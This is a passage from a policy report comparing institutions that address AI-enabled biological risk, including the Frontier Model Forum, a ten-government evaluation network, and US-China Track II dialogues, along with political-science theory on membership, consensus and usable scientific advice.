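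The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could answer some of the criticism with little effort by opening its biological thresholds to public comment. They contain no laboratory methods and would be fairly safe to debate in public. The FMF has already opened another document, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, to public comment until 21 December 2026.

Three FMF members are planning a body with more power. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares to the one that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would support outside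 testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The FMF does none of these things. Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of assessments. A person who had worked with the FMF doubted that such a body would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations in response to public concern.

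### Ten governments and a new name

The government network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although the best models anyone can download are Chinese. NTI and Concordia AI's working group on evaluation practice includes Chinese evaluators, but it is not an intergovernmental body.

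The members set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They adopted the present name after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, when the United Kingdom also became coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, spoke mainly about public trust, which the government sees as necessary for people to adopt AI.

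"Safety" was probably dropped from the name because some members had become uncomfortable with the word. The British and American institutes had already removed it from their names, while those of Canada and Singapore kept it. A government can support the word "measurement" whether it worries more about catastrophe or about falling behind economically.

The new name also describes the work fairly accurately. The network's guidance is as relevant to a firm choosing software to screen job applicants as to an official worried about weapons. That breadth may keep all ten governments involved, but it means the network has to divide its attention between biology and everything else AI can do.

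### The guidance of July 2026

The network's first guidance document came from the San Diego meeting, where members held workshops with researchers and companies. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AISI, listed eight points of agreement and five open questions in February 2026. The agreed points were fairly general, for example that evaluators should know their purpose before they start. The open questions were harder and included what evaluators should keep secret and whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm.

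Britain then led the work of turning the discussions into detailed advice, which drew heavily on guidelines from NIST, the American standards agency. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in time for a meeting in Seoul in July. It has not published the names of the drafters or the rule members used to approve the text.

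The document is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It covers tests that software can mark automatically, and advises evaluators to proceed roughly as follows:

1. Decide what the test is for, and define exactly what ability it should measure.
2. Choose existing tests that measure that ability. Check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model may have seen the questions in training.
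3. Adjust the instructions and settings until the model performs at a level that suits the purpose of the test, and record each change.
4. Begin with small trial runs. In the full run, keep complete records, including the version of the model, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards were on.
5. Read samples of the answers for errors, refusals, cheating and signs that the model knows it is being tested. Report how uncertain the result is.

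In the third step, an evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions until the score rises may end up with instructions that suit only the questions used for the adjustments. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into separate groups. With a test of 322 questions, like SecureBio's, an evaluator might study five closely, use about 240 to adjust the settings and save the remaining 77 for the final score.

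A drawback of the division is that a score based on 77 questions is imprecise. If the model answered half of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, so a five-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance. The network does say that its proportions are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each group matters more.

This advice would prevent many of the misunderstandings that NTI's working group wants to address, such as two evaluators unknowingly using different levels of reasoning effort. But the document leaves out much of what biosecurity specialists need, including red-teaming, safeguard tests, expert assessments, agents, uplift studies and how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow every step when running a virology test and still not know whether the score is worrying. UK AISI says agents are the next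 priority.

### Joint work on biology

The network's guidance has no section on biology, and there is no public sign that all ten members have tested a model for biological risks together. The closest example is the joint test of o1 by the British and American institutes, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among biological evaluations that used both benchmarks and red-teaming. It shows that such cooperation is possible between governments that trust each other with sensitive results.

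Canada's institute has made the most relevant contribution since then. UK AISI reports that the Canadian institute argued, in a paper for the network, that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material such as biological test questions and ways around safeguards. The FMF made a similar recommendation in 2025, so companies and governments already agree on much of the principle.

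Some members may also end up with similar biological tests without planning to, because the European Commission and the American institute have both hired SecureBio. Using the same contractor would make their results easier to compare, but a flaw in its methods could affect both sets of results.

### Speed, evidence and standing

Neither body published guidance quickly. The FMF published its first brief on biology almost 17 months after it was founded. The network took about 20 months to publish its first guidance on any subject, as long as the OPCW's working group on AI took to produce its report.

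The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has since been more productive. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026. Four of the briefs dealt specifically with biology and appeared within about seven months. The next one took another year, during which Anthropic and OpenAI both released major new models with extra biological safeguards in case the models could give a novice meaningful help. A small group of companies can publish quickly when it wants to, but nothing obliges the FMF to continue.

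The companies have better access to unpublished evidence, though outsiders see little of it. Government institutes depend mostly on voluntary agreements with each developer for access, and what one institute learns does not automatically reach the other nine. Kenya's membership, for instance, does not entitle it to see the results of a confidential American test. The network has published no arrangement for sharing such results.

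Law could change this by giving public bodies powers that an association of companies cannot give itself. The European Commission can already enforce the AI Act, and in November 2026 Australia announced plans to make frontier developers allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce the Australian rules with technical expertise from the Australian AI Safety Institute, although the government has not yet published a draft law.

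Government institutes also have more credibility with outsiders, because voters and legislatures can hold them to account and they do not sell the models they test. They are not entirely disinterested, since their governments want domestic AI industries to grow and the public to use AI. Their membership is also geographically narrow, with Kenya the only African member and no members from Latin America.

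China's absence weakens both bodies when the model in question is Chinese. If six American companies warned that a competitor's free model could help someone make a pathogen, its developer could dismiss the warning as commercially motivated, and Beijing could dismiss the same warning from ten other governments as political. Even if the testing were excellent, the people best able to act on it would have had no part in it.

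## Unofficial dialogues between rival states

China belongs to neither the companies' association nor the government network, but Chinese experts take part in unofficial dialogues, often called Track II talks. Well-connected people from rival countries meet in these talks but do not negotiate for their governments. Two of the dialogues have published advice on AI-enabled biological risk. One began as a discussion of military AI, and the other brings together leading AI scientists.

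### Agreement without a mandate

A diplomat who accepts a sentence in a treaty text commits a government to it and gives away something the government might have traded later. A retired general at an unofficial meeting can accept the same sentence without doing either. One unhappy participant also cannot block the unofficial text, because an organisation that dislikes it can decline to endorse it.

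Unofficial groups have found it easier than governments to agree on wording about the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. In December 2025, three American organisations and several Chinese ones endorsed a text with a footnote calling the guidelines "a useful example and precedent". Governments were still arguing over a single sentence about them at the Biological Weapons Convention talks in August 2026. Agreement was easier for the endorsers partly because they were already sympathetic to the guidelines. One of them, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, has the guidelines on its website.

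Rival states also share some interests. In March 2024, The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* urged Washington and Beijing to begin their planned official talks by discussing AI tools that could help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons, because neither government wants terrorists to have them. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, suggests that openly released biological models could force states to cooperate, since the risks are not confined to one country. Even so, a government that wants to stop terrorists may still refuse to reveal what its own scientists can do.

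### From military AI to biology

INHR, a Geneva organisation with an American parent, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, jointly run the first dialogue. They call it trilateral because it brings together Americans, Chinese and people from other countries. It mainly covers the safety of military AI. According to INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), the participants include retired generals, diplomats, technical specialists and company staff from 13 countries: China, the United States, India, South Korea, Russia and eight other European countries. INHR says the dialogue is open to more states, but none of the countries it lists are in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East.

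In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. In 2025 the group consulted other specialists at events they were likely to attend anyway: the AI for Good summit and a Biological Weapons Convention meeting, both in Geneva, and the World AI Conference in Shanghai. INHR's experts then developed the recommendations from these discussions, and CNAS experts helped draft them.

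The working group's members took part as individuals, and INHR warns that the text does not necessarily reflect all their views, without saying who disagreed or about what. INHR asked organisations, not the participants, to endorse the result, so the endorsements carry more weight than the signatures on the AIxBio Global Forum's 2025 statement, which came with a disclaimer about employers. The process took 19 months, about as long as the chemical weapons treaty's working group on AI needed for a much more detailed report. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate part of their wealth, funded the work.

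### Fourteen endorsements

Fourteen organisations had endorsed the recommendations when INHR issued them in December 2025.

| Country, as INHR lists it | Endorsing organisations |
|---|---|
| China | Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy; Horizon Insights Center; a plant science laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| China and Singapore | Concordia AI |
| Guinea and Switzerland | Centre du Commerce International pour le Développement |
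| India | United Services Institution of India |
| Poland | Alethia |
| Russia | St Petersburg State University |
| Switzerland | IBBIS |
| Switzerland and United States | INHR |
| United Kingdom | Ailurus |
| United States | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; Council on Strategic Risks; Sentinel Bio |

CNAS is missing from the list because it does not endorse documents as an institution. The list also includes no ministry, regulator or developer of leading general-purpose models. One plant science laboratory cannot speak for an organisation as large as the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

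The Russian endorsement may not have lasted. An undated copy of INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* omits St Petersburg State University without giving a reason, and adds Pour Demain, which works in Belgium and Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia in Hong Kong. This copy is apparently a later one, because it corrects a typing error. Whether the text can be cited as proof of Russian support depends on the version.

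### Twenty recommendations

INHR limited the recommendations to outcomes that could do serious harm worldwide. They cover both general-purpose models and models trained on biological data. The main ones ask governments to:

- set screening policies for DNA suppliers, their customers and the makers of benchtop synthesis machines
- require regular safety evaluations for the most dangerous capabilities, and consider what should happen when a model has one
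- build their own capacity to probe models for dangerous abilities, without making a dangerous organism in the laboratory to prove that a design works
- consider limiting access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data
- choose one agency as the contact point for other governments, and share information about threats
- consider giving the Biological Weapons Convention a source of scientific support on AI and other new technologies

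Only four of the 20 recommendations are about international cooperation. A government could carry out most of the others without trusting a rival or waiting for it to act first. That probably made the text easier to endorse in both Washington and Beijing, and it lets sympathetic officials start work at home.

The item on model weights is the most surprising, because Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download, and four China-based organisations endorsed it. But governments need only consider "whether and how" to limit access, so a government could decide against any limit and still have followed the advice.

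INHR's glossary defines biosafety, biosecurity and the two kinds of model, but not "capabilities of concern" or "high-consequence". Those terms determine which models the measures cover, so two governments could accept all 20 recommendations and still regulate different models.

Most of the dialogue's published recommendations deal with developers, laboratories and malicious users. They reaffirm the norm against biological weapons but do not ask any government to disclose anything about its military research. Retired generals should be well placed to discuss the danger that states themselves will misuse AI to develop such weapons, a subject outside the remit of the UN's scientific panel, and participants may have discussed state programmes in private.

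### The scientists' meeting in London

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023. Its founders were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The first four dialogues took place near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The fifth was at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, hosted the London meeting with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

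The participants drafted and signed a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse within the three days. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four founders and other prominent AI researchers among the signatories. The statement expresses more urgency about cyberattacks than about biological misuse. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and thought the same was happening more slowly in biology.

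The full English text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), asks states to recognise the common threat and commit to preventing it. The signatories give the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. Their requests on biology are more specific than INHR's:

- **Access.** Until wider defences mature, only vetted users should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets. For models that companies keep on their own computers, this means identity checks, monitoring and training the model to refuse.
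- **Open models.** Developers should remove the most hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of models they plan to release for download. Governments should help to secure the most worrying pathogen datasets.
- **Testing.** Leading AI countries should be able to test for themselves whether a model helps experts or novices misuse biology. The authorities should see potentially dangerous systems early, under a graded scheme like the biosafety levels that match a laboratory's precautions to the organisms it handles.
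- **DNA synthesis.** Governments and experts should coordinate internationally on comprehensive, mandatory screening as an immediate priority.
- **Defence.** Governments should invest in detecting and containing outbreaks, especially in regions where biosecurity is weak, without advancing offensive capabilities in the process.

The proposal to filter training data matters because refusals and monitoring offer little protection once a user has a copy of the model. The London signatories share some of the doubts that Carter and colleagues recorded in 2024. They accept that filtering is not a lasting solution and argue only that it may slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, which seems reasonable.

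The signatories want a legal compact on cyberattacks that would set the capability level at which developers must test a model and delay its release. They propose no such compact for biology, even though a mass-casualty biological attack could be far deadlier than most cyberattacks. The difference probably reflects their view of the timing, but it means the biological section has no agreed point at which anyone must stop.

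The summary of the evidence is brief and a little one-sided. The signatories wrote that by mid-2025 AI could help novices with some steps of laboratory work. This is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues but omits the trial's main result, that AI made no measurable difference to how many people finished. The signatories also wrote that genome models had generated new viable organisms, but did not mention that the published examples were phages.

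The series has mostly drawn on people who work on AI. The organisers' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, identifies 47 signatories of earlier statements, none with a listed post in microbiology, medicine or public health. The London meeting may have attracted a different group, since biology was on the agenda. Past signatories include people from Anthropic, ByteDance and Zhipu AI, so the dialogues have had access to inside knowledge from American and Chinese companies. The Safe AI Forum says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

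### Have governments acted on the advice?

Some government measures resemble the recommendations, but it is hard to show that the recommendations caused them. The White House issued its DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, after both texts, but President Trump had ordered officials to write enforceable rules in May 2025, before either. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention decided in 2022 to develop a scientific mechanism, three years before INHR recommended that they consider one. The UN has posted INHR's recommendations on its website for disarmament meetings, but this does not mean that any state has adopted them.

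The closest match to INHR's idea of an official contact point came in September 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same arrangement. At the time, both governments planned to hold the next exchange in November. Neither description mentions biology, which The Diplomat had proposed putting at the top of the agenda two and a half years earlier.

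The channel could still be useful if an AI system contributed to a biological incident, because officials would have someone to call. Sharing information before an incident looks less likely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump, who believes the United States is at least a year ahead, told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up."

Participants in the scientists' dialogues have had direct access to officials, at least in China. They met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing meeting in 2024 and the Shanghai meeting in 2025. In Beijing they presented "red lines", one of which would prohibit AI systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction. The organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic, but the organisers have an obvious interest in saying so, and enthusiasm at a meeting does not commit a government to anything.

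These dialogues may also have a gradual influence through the people who attend. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, links the creation of China's AI safety institute to years of work by Chinese experts who had joined international discussions of the risks. Its examples include the Bletchley Park summit and a global statement on extinction risk. Carnegie also stresses China's domestic priorities, and its examples are not IDAIS meetings, so its account supports the general idea more than any claim about IDAIS.

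Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with Pugwash, the Cold War conferences of scientists that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The comparison comes from a sympathetic source, since Noema is published by the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. Pugwash had been meeting since 1957 when it won the prize, and a dialogue on AI may not have decades to prove itself.

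### Candour, reach and the guest list

Organisers of unofficial talks often say that participants speak more freely there than in official ones. Outsiders cannot check this directly, but the London statement offers some support. Yao and Zhang, who work at a Chinese state university, signed its call for mandatory DNA screening although China has no national screening policy. A Chinese diplomat could hardly have done so without instructions.

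Some dialogues are also less unofficial than others because their participants work for the state. A Chinese or Russian university that endorses a text may have reason to believe its government will not object. If so, the endorsement is weaker evidence of independent opinion but better evidence of what the government might tolerate.

These dialogues may be useful even if nobody adopts their advice. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton argues that leaders often act on suspicion more than on facts, and that biological tools give almost no indication of their owner's intentions. If the United States tries to deny China access to the most advanced AI, Beijing might suspect it of planning biological weapons, and each side's precautions could then alarm the other. Retired generals and diplomats who have heard such fears first-hand can explain them at home. But people who accept an invitation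 to a dialogue usually favour cooperation already, and they may underestimate how suspicious their colleagues who don't attend are.

The organisers choose whom to invite, and the same names recur. Five of the 14 organisations that endorsed INHR's text have staff on the public membership list of the AIxBio Global Forum. Bengio and Yao signed both the forum's statement and the one from London, and Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, whose biosafety centre endorsed INHR's text, also signed the forum's statement. Familiarity helps people from rival countries trust one another, but the overlap means that a government should not treat these texts as independent confirmations of the same view.

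Who takes part in these dialogues matters most for the Biological Weapons Convention, where Iran and Russia have raised most of the recent objections to the overall package. INHR lists no Iranian participants, and its one Russian endorser is missing from what seems to be the newer version. The INHR dialogue has done better at connecting Americans and Chinese, who also disagree in the treaty talks, but a text they both accept would still need support from states that had no participants.

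## What the bodies have in common and what each choice costs

The table sets the main bodies side by side. A dash means that there is no known public rule on the point.

| Body | Convener | Members | How they join | Decision rule | Information rule | Output | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIxBio Global Forum | NTI | More than 25 individuals from several sectors | Invitation | — | Its evaluation group discusses public information only | A statement and working group guidance | Developers, funders and governments that choose to |
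| Planned treaty mechanism | States parties | One expert per willing state, plus a committee of up to 25 | Governments nominate | Consensus, with details in dispute | Closed meetings | Yearly reports | States parties |
| OPCW board and its AI group | OPCW Director-General | 25 and 15 individual experts | Director-General appoints the board | Consensus in the AI group | — | Reports with recommendations | Mainly OPCW staff |
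| WHO advisory group | WHO | 20 individuals | Open call | — | — | Advice to WHO | WHO, then national authorities |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly | 40 individuals | Open call, then appointment | Broad agreement | — | Annual reports | Governments, with no duty to respond |
| SBRC | IBBIS hosts it | Companies and individual experts | Organisations pay fees, experts do not | Rough consensus, then a poll | Members fix weaknesses before announcing them | Definitions and test sets | DNA suppliers and regulators |
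| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Six AI developers | Entry conditions | Board with one seat per company | Three levels of disclosure | Briefs and private warnings | Mainly its own members |
| Government network | Member governments | Ten governments | — | — | — | Testing guidance | Organisations that test models |
| INHR dialogue | INHR and CNAS | Individuals from 13 countries | Invitation | Organisations endorse the text or decline | — | Recommendations | Governments |
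| IDAIS | Safe AI Forum | Mostly AI scientists | Invitation | Participants sign | — | Statements | Governments and developers |

None of these bodies can compel an AI developer or a DNA supplier to do anything. The OPCW comes closest to acting on its own advice, because its Director-General can instruct its staff. Several of the others have no known rule for settling disagreements, which will matter much more when they move from issuing general texts to making recommendations that cost somebody money.

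The bodies differ most in how many people they admit and how precise their output is. Political scientists have studied both choices for decades, mostly in trade and environmental policy, where there are far more institutions to compare.

### Matching an institution to its problem

The standard account comes from Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*. They assume that states design institutions deliberately to advance their own goals, so differences in design should follow from differences in the problems that states face. Four features of a problem matter most in their account:

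- **Distribution.** Several agreements are possible, and they favour different states.
- **Enforcement.** Everyone gains from the agreement, but each state could gain more by cheating.
- **Number.** Many states have a stake, or a few matter much more than the rest.
- **Uncertainty.** States do not know what others are doing, what others want or what the consequences of an agreement will be.

Koremenos and her co-authors then offer 16 conjectures about how these problems affect five features of an institution. The table gives some of the conjectures, with examples from biology.

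| Design feature | What it settles | What the theory predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may join | Narrower when cheating is tempting, wider when states disagree over who gains | The Frontier Model Forum admits few, the treaty mechanism every state party |
| Scope | Which subjects the institution covers | Broader when costs and benefits fall unevenly | The treaty talks pair scientific advice with help for peaceful biology |
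| Centralisation | Whether one body gathers information, settles disputes or enforces rules | Greater when states are unsure of the facts | The UN panel writes one assessment for all governments |
| Control | Who decides, and who can block a decision | Each member has less power as numbers grow, but more power to block when consequences are hard to foresee | Any state can stop a text in the treaty talks |
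| Flexibility | How easily members can adjust the arrangement | Greater under uncertainty, smaller with many members | SBRC can put a finished proposal to its members in two weeks |

A small club is safer where cheating is the main worry, because each extra member might cheat, and punishing a cheat can disrupt cooperation among everyone else. Strict entry conditions, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, also help when members are unsure of one another's intentions, because only a serious applicant will go to the trouble of meeting them. When the main dispute is over who benefits, a larger group helps because it has more room for trades, and each state worries less about how it fares against any single rival.

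AI-enabled biological risk combines these problems. A developer could promise to restrict a biodesign tool and then release it anyway, which is a reason to keep the group small. But many developing countries fear that safety rules will cut them off from useful technology, and including them requires a large group. Membership can't solve both problems at once. Koremenos and colleagues suggest using a different feature for each, such as restricted membership for cheating and broader scope for unequal gains.

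The Biological Weapons Convention talks have combined a very wide membership with a broad scope. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) surveyed all 183 states then in the treaty on what a scientific mechanism should cover, and 42 replied. International cooperation was rated important or essential by 16 of the 17 respondents from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, compared with seven of the 16 Western respondents. The sample was small and voluntary, but the gap suggests that a mechanism that covered only risks would have struggled to win support.

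NTI made a similar point about aviation in its 2024 paper on the forum. ICAO exists to help air travel grow and treats safety as part of that growth. NTI thought a body for AI and biology would need the same approach to keep the support of industry, scientists and governments.

The theory is less helpful on vetoes because two of its conjectures conflict. A treaty with more than 180 members should give each member less control, but great uncertainty about AI should make each member want to keep a veto. The theory gives no way to tell which effect will prevail. Both conjectures are offered as reasoned generalisations, not laws, and they suit treaties better than informal bodies, whose membership often depends on whom the convener already knows.

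### Does a wider membership mean a weaker agreement?

Many scholars and diplomats believe that an institution cannot be both broad and deep. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave this belief a formal basis in 1998. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with a simplified example and argues that it applies only in some cases.

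Suppose eleven countries around a lake vote on a single pollution limit for all of them. Under majority voting, they end up with the limit the middle country prefers, because a majority would vote down anything stricter or looser. If the countries are numbered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, the middle country is number six when all eleven join. If only the first five join, it is number three, and the limit is stricter. On this view, a treaty should start with the countries that want the strictest limits and admit the others later, as they become willing to do more.

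Gilligan objects that the conclusion depends on giving every country the same limit. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set different limits for different countries, and many other treaties can too. Oddly, a single limit would also let countries one and two pollute more than before and still comply.

In Gilligan's own model, countries negotiate a separate pollution limit for each country. One country proposes a treaty, which takes effect only if every invited country accepts. In one example, four countries would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among the first four cuts the total to about 3.5. A treaty among all five cuts it to about 2.2, even though the fifth country reduces its pollution by only a third.

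Three of the original members also cut more deeply in the larger treaty, going from 1 unit to 0.11 rather than to 0.33 as in the smaller one. The country that wrote the proposal gives up slightly less than before. The fifth country's cuts make the treaty more valuable to everyone else, so the proposer can ask for more in return.

Gilligan acknowledges a weakness in the model. The fifth country would be better off staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own. It joins only because the model assumes that a single refusal stops the treaty for that round, but real treaties rarely need every relevant country to join before they take effect.

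Still, the argument applies fairly well to practical measures against biological risk. A country with AI developers could test their models, a country with DNA suppliers could require them to screen, and a country with neither could improve its detection of outbreaks. An agreement among many countries could therefore set substantial requirements that differ by country. Wide membership may matter even more for biological risk than for pollution control, because one supplier that does not screen can undo much of the protection that other suppliers' screening provides.

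The argument does not apply well to findings and definitions, because governments cannot each have their own version of a sentence about what AI can do, and a shared list of dangerous sequences is useful only if everyone uses the same one. Members of a body that writes such texts are in the same position as countries voting on a single limit. Most bodies in this field produce reports, statements or standards, so they face the trade-off in its hardest form.

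The trade-off between breadth and depth may ease with time. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups of states reach shallower initial trade agreements, but that this trade-off should not appear in follow-up agreements. If scientific advice works the same way, little would be lost by starting the treaty mechanism modestly, provided that states can build on it later.

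### The arithmetic of consensus

Requiring consensus makes it much harder for large bodies to agree. If each member independently accepts a text with probability 0.98, the probability that all *n* members accept it is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 67% for 20 members and about 2% for 190, which is slightly more than the membership of the Biological Weapons Convention.

To bring the larger body back up to a 67% chance of agreement, each member would have to be about 99.8% likely to accept. Changing the rule would be far easier. On average, about four of the 190 members would object, so a text that could pass despite ten objections would succeed more than 99% of the time.

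Real negotiators do not decide independently, which can make agreement more or less likely. Delegations redraft a text to remove objections before anyone asks for a decision, and they follow their allies. If the 190 states voted as three blocs, each with a 98% chance of accepting, the chance of agreement would be 94%. But objections tend to come from the same few governments, and a government with a fixed objection will not drop it just because the other 189 accept the text. States also withhold agreement on one subject to gain something on another, as Russia did in August 2026. The calculation therefore does not predict how the treaty talks will end, but it does show why a very large body needs either long preparation or a rule that allows some dissent.

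Revill and colleagues think that any group of fewer than ten will lack regional and scientific range. One of their interviewees said the European Union chose to have seven chief scientific advisers because research favoured odd numbers and found that fewer than five could not cover enough science. A group of about 25 is still manageable, but it can't cover every relevant field. When any state can send whomever it likes, discussion may drift from science towards politics. In the survey by Revill and colleagues, 23 states preferred a limited membership and 12 an open one.

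The mechanism that states have since drafted combines a large group with a small one, an open Review Group and a committee of up to 25. A two-tier body is meant to allow wide consultation in the large group and drafting in the small one. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes a similar dilemma in treaties. Offering every state the same agreement ignores differences in how burdensome compliance is for them, while negotiating many separate agreements takes a lot of work.

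If each member of a 25-member committee has a 0.98 probability of accepting a text, all 25 will accept it about 60% of the time. Under the text that delegations agreed in August, the committee would report through the larger Review Group. The small committee will be worth creating if the Review Group only forwards its report, but if all the Review Group's experts must approve every sentence, the chance of agreement falls back towards 2%.

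Allowing experts to record a minority view would also help. Forman and colleagues worry that governments would judge a minority opinion by the nationality of the scientists who hold it. They suggest describing the disagreement without giving nationalities, or stating a level of confidence that everyone can accept. Anonymity would protect scientists from pressure at home, but political objections would be easier to recognise if dissenters had to sign their reservations.

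### What makes advice usable

Agreement on a text does not mean that anyone will use it. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues concluded that scientific advice is more likely to be effective when it is credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. The paper drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how scientists warn of eruptions.

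*Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) explains how Cash's team used three terms. Advice is credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically sound, relevant if it meets decision-makers' needs, and legitimate if the process was unbiased and treated opposing views and interests fairly.

Applied to four kinds of output in this field, the tests give very different results.

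| Output | Credible? | Relevant? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad statement, such as the forum's in 2025 | Rests on the signatories' reputations, since it gives no references | Weak, because it gives nobody a particular task | Signatories from many countries, but no published procedure for settling the text |
| Reporting template, planned by the forum's evaluation group | Good, if evaluators try it on real tests | High for evaluators, low for most ministries | Doubtful while the members are secret and most countries have no part |
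| Treaty report, from the planned mechanism | Depends on whom governments nominate | States choose the topic, but the answer may come late | Strong, because every state party may take part |
| Screening software, such as IBBIS's free tool | Good, because anyone can inspect and test it | High, because suppliers have to make this decision every day | Fairly good, with developers from four continents |

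When a body improves one quality of its work, it can damage another. Adding more countries to the evaluation group would make its template fairer, but might slow the work so much that the template no longer suited the newest models. Diplomats face a similar trade-off when they decide how detailed the requirements for a treaty report should be. Cash, Clark and colleagues found such trade-offs in fields as different as El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, where the same information had to satisfy several audiences.

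The template and the software, unlike the two texts, let people with different aims work together without first agreeing on how great the danger is. A Chinese and an American evaluator, for example, could fill in the same form even if they disagreed about most other things. Researchers call such things "boundary objects". In *Boundary Work for Sustainable Development*, Clark, Tomich and colleagues count them, along with arrangements for participation and accountability, among the things that matter most in connecting research to decisions.

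A text is also easier to use if it is written for one kind of reader. Gopinathan and colleagues note that WHO, in its handbook, tells guideline writers to identify their audience early and not to write for policymakers, managers and clinicians all at once. The forum's 2025 statement addressed five sectors.

These tests help to explain whether people use advice, but people may use bad advice that looks credible, relevant and fair. Most of the evidence also comes from the management of natural resources, where governments have less to hide than in biological defence.

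### Why specific guidance is harder to agree

Nobody has much reason to oppose a recommendation that safeguards on biodesign tools be proportionate to the risk, but a developer could accept it and change nothing. Developers would know exactly what to do if the recommendation were instead to check a user's identity before granting access to any tool above a certain level. But a small laboratory might object to the cost, a company to the level, and a government to being told how to regulate.

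Even a slight loss of support can be serious under consensus. If the added detail lowers each member's chance of accepting from 98% to 95%, the chance that all 20 members of a body accept falls from 67% to 36%.

The best evidence that detailed obligations deter states from joining treaties comes from *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013), which analysed more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with more specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect. More countries joined treaties that offered financial or technical help, and treaties that had a procedure for settling disputes.

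Bernauer and colleagues could study only treaties that governments had concluded, and the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty. Inspections of a factory's emissions are also less sensitive than inspections of a defence laboratory. Their result on assistance seems more likely to apply to biological risk. Free screening software and WHO's online tool for assessing laboratory risks both reduce the expense or effort of following a recommendation, and so may make it easier to accept.

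The bodies in this field have found several ways to be specific without losing too many members. The OPCW's AI group addressed almost all its recommendations to the OPCW alone, so few outsiders had a reason to resist them. SBRC labels disputed sequences as disputed and publishes the rest. NTI issued its detailed requests separately from the forum's 2025 statement. All three approaches are sensible, but NTI's has a drawback, because a request that only the convener supports carries less weight.

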